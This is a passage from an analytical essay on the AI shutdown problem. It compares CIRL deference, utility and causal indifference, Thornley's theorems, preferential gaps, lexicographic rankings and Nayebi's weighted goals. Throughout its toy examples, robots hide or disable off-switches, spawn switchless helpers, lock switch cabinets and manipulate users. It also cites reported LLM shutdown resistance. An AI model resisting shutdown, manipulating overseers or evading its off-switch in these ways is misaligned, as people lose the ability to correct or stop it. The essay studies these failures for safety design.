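A defender can answer that a robot shouldn't always defer to someone who makes mistakes, as Milli and colleagues argue. Neth accepts this only if the robot's starting belief is reasonable, and doesn't think deferring in most cases is enough. Misleading answers are common, and a single failure could be irreversible.

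A commenter on *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* argues that human error does little harm if the robot knows exactly how people err and its starting belief gives the truth some probability. In the commenter's view, the problem is a robot whose model of people or of their values is wrong. Carey's game supports this, since the human there is almost perfectly rational and the robot ignores her anyway. One of the post's authors replies that removing every error from a model of people seems impossible, and would prefer methods that tolerate errors, perhaps by maintaining several models of the human.

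Neth thinks anyone who wants to prove that AI will be beneficial faces a dilemma, because strong assumptions give interesting guarantees that may not apply to real systems, while weak assumptions apply widely but prove little. That seems right about guarantees that a robot will *always* defer. The thresholds are more modest and more useful. A designer can learn from them, for instance, that the rose robot tolerates a combined error of 10% and the hotel robot only 1.2%. But a designer can't use them to detect a missing feature or a reversed sign, because a robot calculates its threshold with the same faulty model.

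### Why tests of language models don't settle the matter

Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, found that several leading language models sometimes interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Several of the robots described so far would do the same, for different reasons. The coffee robot would do it because its goal is fixed, an overconfident assistant because it is too sure that the user wants the task finished, and Carey's faulty robot because of a typing error.

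Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, the follow-up that traced much of this behaviour to unclear instructions, also found that the models always complied when the order to shut down came after they had finished the task. These results fit a helpful robot with a wrong idea of what its user wants, but they also fit a system that follows the clearest instruction and has no beliefs about her welfare. Davaripour (2026), in *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B*, likewise treats a model's choice to keep running as behaviour, not as evidence of a motive.

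A more direct test would vary how reliable the person giving the order is. When the stakes are equal, a system that is 90% sure of its action should start to comply once it has good evidence that the person is right more than 90% of the time. If it complied at some other point, the theorem would still be true, but it would not describe that system.

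## Designs meant to comply whatever the robot's confidence

The robots described so far comply because they have some doubt and the order gives them information. This reason to comply disappears if a robot is confident and wrong. Carey's robot with the sign error valued a loss of 50 at +54 and treated its owner's order to stop as a mistake.

Some designers therefore try to make the robot comply without changing its beliefs, by changing the reward it receives when someone stops it or which outcomes it prefers. Carey's robot is a good test for such designs because nothing its owner says about the job will change its beliefs.

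### Paying the robot to stop

The oldest of these proposals, *utility indifference*, goes back to a 2010 report by Stuart Armstrong, and Soares and colleagues developed it in 2015. When someone presses the shutdown button, the robot receives a payment for what it loses. Let N be the reward it expects if nobody presses the button and S the reward it expects if someone does. The payment is N − S. If the probability of a press is p, the robot expects

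(1 − p)N + p(S + N − S) = N

Since p drops out, the robot gains nothing by making a press more or less likely. The earlier robot got 8 for finishing its work if the button wasn't pressed. After a press, it got 1 for shutting down and 0 for anything else, so it had a reason to hide the button. If it gets an extra 7 after any press, it gets 8 for shutting down and 7 for anything else, so it still obeys but no longer has a reason to hide the button.

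This works even if N is wrong. If a robot mistakenly expects 54 from a job, the reward it receives for stopping still makes up for the 54.

The weakness is that the robot plans as if nobody will ever press the button. Suppose it can build a helper program to take over its work, and the helper would earn 8.5 instead of 8 but has no off switch. Building the helper raises N to 8.5, so the robot builds it. When someone presses the button, the robot shuts down but the helper keeps running.

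Carey tries three payments in the sign-error game, again with a hard-wired shutdown and a buttonless route to the bold job. The amounts 60 and 0.1 below are illustrative.

| Payment for shutting down | Faulty robot | Working robot | Value to the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large and fixed, say 60 | shuts itself down | shuts itself down too | 0 |
| What it expects from carrying on, if avoiding the button loses 0.1 | goes past the button and stops on order | does the safe job | 0.9 |
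| What it expects from carrying on, if avoiding the button gains 0.1 | avoids the button | does as ordered | below 0 |

A fixed reward for shutting down has to exceed the 54 that the faulty robot may expect otherwise. But a robot that functions properly can earn at most 2 by working, so it also shuts down to collect the reward, and no work gets done.

Equal rewards work only if avoiding the button is slightly worse than passing it. Carey thinks avoiding it could just as realistically be slightly better, for instance because the robot can reuse the button's parts or computing power. A change of 0.2 in the robot's reward then brings back the 5% chance of losing 50.

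The designer could include such gains in the compensating reward, so that the robot is always indifferent. But then its preferences often don't determine what it does. The robot could let the human break ties, but it is indifferent whenever it could shut down, so she would have to make all those decisions herself. Carey leaves the problem unresolved.

A related approach changes how the robot learns. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong showed in 2016 that, with some learning algorithms, repeated interruptions don't distort what a robot learns. *The Veto Variable* points out that this guarantee covers only those algorithms and holds only as learning time approaches infinity.

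*Causal indifference*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, deals with the helper program. The robot separately imagines that someone has set the switch to "carry on" and to "stop". It picks the plan with the best total score over the two cases, ignoring any influence it has on which case occurs. In the "stop" case, its score drops by k if anything it started is still running. With k = 10, building the helper scores 8.5 − 10 = −1.5 and working alone scores 8, so the robot works alone. A k of 10 would be too small if the robot were so overconfident that it expected the helper to add 1,000.

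Neither kind of indifference gives the robot a reason to be honest. Carey and Everitt describe a robot that does better by manipulating its user, who may then fail to ask for a shutdown she wants. With either kind of indifference, the robot manipulates her and then obeys whatever she says. She gets −1/4 on average, whereas she would have got 0 if the robot had shut down.

### What counts as complying

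That robot is perfectly obedient, so obedience alone doesn't keep people in control. Carey and Everitt distinguish several properties.

- *Obedience*: the robot and any helpers it has created shut down whenever the human asks, even in situations where she normally wouldn't ask.
- *Vigilance*, a property of the human: she asks for shutdown whenever carrying on would be worse for her on average, given what she knows. She may also ask at other times.
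- *Caution*: shutting the robot down leaves her with at least 0 on average.
- *Shutdown instructability*: the robot is obedient and cautious, and it behaves in a way that keeps her vigilant.
- *Shutdown alignment*: the robot shuts down whenever a vigilant human would have to ask, whether or not she does ask.
- *Non-obstruction*: she does at least as well as with shutdown, even if she changes her mind about what she wants and acts accordingly.

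These properties can come apart. In the table, the changes of mind are ones that leave her as vigilant as before.

| Robot | Obedient | Instructable | Shutdown aligned | Non-obstructive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't manipulate a vigilant user, and obeys her | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Manipulates her into asking for the opposite of what she wants, then does the opposite of what she asks | no | no | yes | no |
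| Obeys her, but has made itself indispensable | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Always shuts down | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The manipulative robot shuts down exactly when the human would want it to. But if she simply wanted the robot to obey her, it would give her −1, while shutdown would give her 0. The robot that always shuts down has every property in the table but is useless, so a designer also needs to measure how well the robot works.

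An instructable robot gives the human an average utility of at least 0. Whenever carrying on would be worse than stopping, she asks the robot to stop and it does. Otherwise, carrying on is at least as good as stopping. She therefore does at least as well as she would with a robot that always stops, and caution means that such a robot gives her at least 0 on average.

Obedience is the easiest of these properties to test, because a tester can insert a shutdown request at any point. *ShutdownMod* (2026) tests AI systems this way, using recordings of tasks unrelated to shutdown.

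Carey and Everitt also prove that a robot that learns preferences in an assistance game is shutdown aligned under four conditions.

1. What it has observed tells it for certain what the human values.
2. Its decision determines whether it shuts down.
3. She never asks for shutdown when carrying on would be better.
4. Apart from her own values, it knows everything she has observed.

The first condition requires the robot's certainty to be correct, so a confident but mistaken robot fails it. Another theorem by Carey and Everitt derives a weak form of instructability from shutdown alignment, but it assumes the robot cannot rule out that shutdown is better. The two results are hard to combine because a robot that meets all four conditions already knows when shutdown is better.

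In one of their examples, a preference-learning robot distorts its user's report of what she wants and then corrects for the distortion. Her payoff is slightly more than 2/3 if the robot is right about how she responds, and −2/3 if it is wrong. If the robot instead follows her undistorted report, her payoff is 2/3 in both cases.

Carey and Everitt's algorithm maximises any reward the designer chooses, but only over plans that are obedient and cautious and keep the human vigilant. If such a plan exists, the one the algorithm selects is instructable by definition. But a robot can't check vigilance or caution without knowing the human's utility, and a designer who could specify that utility would have little need for an off switch. Carey and Everitt suggest substitutes for these checks, such as having AI advisers debate a plan in front of the human, or favouring actions with small or reversible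 effects.

### Why ordinary preferences lead to interference

Giving the robot equal utility whether or not it is shut down failed because a small gain was enough to make it prefer one outcome. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proves three theorems showing that the difficulty is much more general. The robot can leave the shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one, and its choice changes only the probability of a press.

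Suppose the button has a 30% chance of being pressed if the robot leaves it alone, 10% if the robot tries to prevent a press, and 90% if it tries to cause one. If the robot values carrying on at 8 and shutdown at 0, the expected value is 5.6 for leaving the button alone, 7.2 for preventing a press and 0.8 for causing one, so the robot interferes to stay on. If a designer raises the value of shutdown to 10, these figures become 8.6, 8.2 and 9.8, and the robot interferes to get itself switched off.

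The first theorem shows that this doesn't depend on maximising expected utility. Thorstad counts six assumptions:

- The robot's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
- Its preferences are transitive.
- It prefers a higher chance of a better outcome.
- Shifting probability between outcomes it is indifferent between makes no difference to it.
- It plans by predicting its own later choices.
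- It doesn't care about tampering with the button in itself.

Any such robot that prefers one result, pressed or unpressed, will reliably try to bring it about.

The second theorem suggests that a useful robot will often have such a preference. Suppose a robot is indifferent between shutdown and pruning ten roses. If it is discriminating enough to prefer pruning eleven roses to pruning ten, it also prefers pruning eleven to shutdown, so it interferes with the button.

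By the third theorem, a patient robot will also give something up now to influence a later press. In the example, cutting the chance of a press from 30% to 10% is worth 1.6. If that happens ten steps ahead and the robot discounts by 5% a step, it will give up as much as 0.96 for it now. If it discounts by half at every step, it will give up less than 0.002, but it will also be bad at any job that takes planning.

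Thornley uses the theorems to guide designers, since a robot that reliably leaves the button alone must violate at least one of the theorems' conditions. At first glance, Thornley found no condition where violating it would clearly help and designers could clearly train a useful robot to do so.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad replies that nobody in Thornley's model has asked the robot to shut down. He adds a step in which a human may first make a request, which can change what the robot prefers. A robot that cares about people's wishes then needn't be indifferent to tampering, so it needn't satisfy the first theorem's last assumption. Thorstad concludes that the theorem doesn't show that catastrophic AI systems are hard to shut down, unless one also assumes that they care little about people or badly misunderstand them.

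This is a fair objection to using the theorem as a forecast, but it is less useful to a designer who wants protection against those faults. Carey's robot updates on the request and carries on anyway. A robot may also be able to disable the button before anyone makes a request, in which case Thornley's original model applies. And as the rose robot showed, caring about people's wishes helps only to the extent that it outweighs the robot's other goals.

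### Leaving some outcomes unranked

*The Shutdown Problem*, an online essay, proposes changing robots' preferences so that the robots don't rank every pair of outcomes. It argues that making sure robots never have the means to resist shutdown would be difficult and would limit their usefulness, since useful robots need limbs, internet access and an understanding of the world.

The missing ranking is different from indifference. A robot that is indifferent between two outcomes will prefer the first if someone improves it slightly, but a robot with a *preferential gap* between them may still have no preference. This blocks the step from ten roses to eleven in the example.

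*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training robots to have preferences only between courses of events that last equally long. Such a robot prefers pruning twelve roses in five days to pruning ten in five days. It has no preference between pruning ten in five days and being shut down after two days, having pruned three. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, the robot maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is.

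Suppose a robot's work is worth 3 if someone shuts it down after two days and 10 if it runs for five. The two outcomes are equally likely, but the robot can lower the chance of an early shutdown to 10% by spending 1 on a stronger lock for its switch cabinet.

| | Shut down after two days | Runs for five days | Ordinary expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the switch alone | 3 | 10 | 6.5 |
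| Buys the lock | 2 | 9 | 8.3 |

An ordinary robot buys the lock. A length-neutral robot compares options only within each column, where the lock lowers the value by 1, so it leaves the switch alone. It would do the same if it wrongly valued five days of work at 10,000, since 10,000 is still more than 9,999. *The Veto Variable* notes that such a robot does not need to be uncertain about its objective.

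The argument only covers interference that takes resources away from the robot's work. *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* claims that such an agent "plausibly" won't spend resources on resisting shutdown. If the robot could use parts of the switch to do slightly better work, worth 3.1 over two days and 10.1 over five, dismantling the switch would be better in both cases. The same small gain made equal pay fail.

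Thorstad's main objection is to the loss of performance. He reviews an experiment in which Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained simulated agents to collect coins on a grid. An agent could press a button to make the game last longer. The researchers wanted agents to choose short and long games equally often and collect as many coins as possible in either, and training came close to this. But if one coin is within reach in a short game and 100 in a long one, an ordinary agent collects 100, while the neutral agent averages 50.5, even though it collects every coin it can in each game.

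Thorstad compares this to someone who decides not to pay taxes because they will have more money whether or not they are jailed, ignoring that not paying makes jail more likely. The neutral agent similarly ignores its own influence on how long it runs. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge the loss. Whether it is worth accepting depends on how often a robot's influence over its own running time is useful and how often it is dangerous. A robot that won't plug itself in to finish the mowing is inconvenient, but its owner can plug it in.

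In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, the human has the incomplete preferences. Like the cook torn between taste and lightness, she can't rank every option. If she also makes mistakes and the robot has no doubt, deferring is always worse than some alternative, as it also is when her preferences fit a single scale. For shutdown, the paper relies on a ranking instead.

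### Putting compliance above the task

In the paper's shutdown game, the robot can follow the human's on-or-off instruction, block a shutdown, cause one, or defer to her. Under the paper's requirements, the robot should never block a shutdown she has ordered or cause one she hasn't, and its preferences about tasks should be independent of its preferences about being on or off.

Given that independence, the robot's utility is the sum of two numbers, one for whether it is on or off and one for the task. If the robot always gets a bonus for being on, it will sometimes block a shutdown, and if it always gets the bonus for being off, it will sometimes cause a shutdown. The paper proves that both requirements can hold for all tasks only if the robot gets the bonus for being in whichever state the human has asked for.

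The bonus must also be large enough. If pruning is worth 10 and complying earns 15, the robot stops when told to. But if blocking the shutdown lets it do two such jobs, it expects 20 and blocks. A robot that overestimates the value of a single job by enough will also block the shutdown. An infinite bonus would rule this out, but then the robot couldn't tell good work from bad, since infinity plus 10 is no more than infinity plus 5.

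The paper's solution is a *lexicographic* ranking, in which the robot first compares options by whether they comply and considers the task only to break ties. No estimate of the task's value, however inflated, can then outweigh an order. The paper recommends building this ranking in, because a robot that had to learn it from examples that don't record the human's orders would come to prefer whichever state was more common in those examples.

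Strict rankings work badly when a robot can't be certain of meeting its top goal. The paper's example is a robot that ranks "do not kill" first and so refuses to drive, because every trip carries some risk. Shutdown is an easier case, since the order is clear and people can prepare for its effects, as a pilot does when the autopilot goes off. But if the robot can make its own compliance slightly more certain, the same problem could return, and it might spend all day testing its switch instead of getting to the roses.

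### What Nayebi's ranked goals guarantee

Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* gives the robot five goals, each with its own score, and adds them up with weights.

| Goal | Score | Example weight |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the human's approval | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting or shutting off | 43 |
| Keep the switch working | 0 at best, −1 at worst | 30 |
| Tell the truth | +1 or −1 | 22 |
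| Avoid irreversible effects | 0 at best, −1 at worst | 21 |
| Do the task well | between −B and B, here −10 and 10 | 1 |

These example weights satisfy Nayebi's conditions when the smallest possible penalty for irreversible effects is a full point. In the proof, a robot that waits scores lowest if it lies, has the largest irreversible effect and does the task as badly as possible, for a total of 43 − 22 − 21 − 10 = −10. The best a robot can score without waiting is −43 + 22 + 10 = −11, so the robot always waits.

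The theorem applies to a one-round version of the partially observable game in which the robot can also send messages. It assumes that the task's utility has a limit B, that the gaps between the weights are large enough, and that the robot optimises exactly. It assumes nothing about the human, who can be careless or badly informed, or about how confident the robot is.

A sign error doesn't change this either, provided that it affects only the task goal and the limit B still applies, because the proof uses only the largest and smallest possible task scores. Nayebi's more general limit on violations, which an error of 104 made useless in Carey's game, must also cover errors in the other goals.

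But the theorem doesn't show that the robot would choose to obey after hearing "stop", because in this game the robot has no move after her answer, and her "stop" takes effect by the rules. The goal of keeping the switch working also adds nothing in the one-round game, because the switch counts as working if "stop" leads to an "off" state, and "off" is defined to include every state that "stop" leads to. The robot leaves the switch alone only because disabling it would mean not waiting.

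Always waiting loses some value, as in the file-deleting example, though truthful messages may recover it. Compliance also doesn't guarantee a good result. Nayebi gives the example of a human who approves everything, including an action worth −2 when shutdown is worth −1.

Nayebi extends the result to many rounds, where breaking a rule now might bring larger rewards later. The proof requires the immediate loss from breaking a rule to exceed anything the robot could gain afterwards. A designer can ensure this through the weights only if the robot discounts the future heavily, valuing a reward at no more than about a third as much with each step of delay. A reward three steps away would count for at most about 4% of an immediate one.

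For more patient robots, Nayebi suggests capping the rewards. An equal cap at every step can't be enough, because it limits the immediate loss as well as the later gains. If the robot values the next step at 99% of this one, the proof must allow for later gains of at least 99 times the largest possible immediate loss, so the cap would have to be much tighter for later steps. The accompanying guarantee that the human benefits over many rounds is weaker still, because it holds only if even the worst approved step is worth B, the most that any step can be worth.

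### Does a confident but mistaken robot still stop?

In this comparison, the robot is certain that its action is good for the human, and it is wrong.

| Source of compliance | Stops when she says so? | Leaves the switch alone beforehand? |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt about what she wants | no, if she ever errs | no, if she ever errs |
| Utility indifference | yes | only if avoiding it brings no gain |
| Causal indifference | yes | yes, if the penalty k is large enough, but it may manipulate her |
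| No ranking between different lengths | yes, if the switch works automatically | yes, if interfering costs something |
| Strict ranking | yes | yes, if the ranking also covers blocking |
| Nayebi's weighted goals | yes, by the rules of the game | yes, in one round |

Every alternative secures compliance more reliably than relying on the robot's doubt. The strict ranking has the fewest exceptions, because neither an inflated estimate nor a small gain can outweigh a shutdown order. But the ranking must also be specified correctly. If the programmers typed the wrong sign in Nayebi's goal of waiting for approval, the robot would never wait. A robot with a wrong definition of shutting down could satisfy its own definition and leave its helpers running.

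These designs still help because the part that has to be right is much smaller than a full account of what people want. Carey's small, verified module would be one such part, provided the robot has no incentive to remove or ignore it and a slight incentive to keep it, even when much of the robot's other programming is wrong. Engineers can test whether a lawnmower's blades stop, but it is harder to define "off" for a system that runs an electricity network, where cutting the power may do more harm than leaving the system running, or for one that has already passed its work to other machines.
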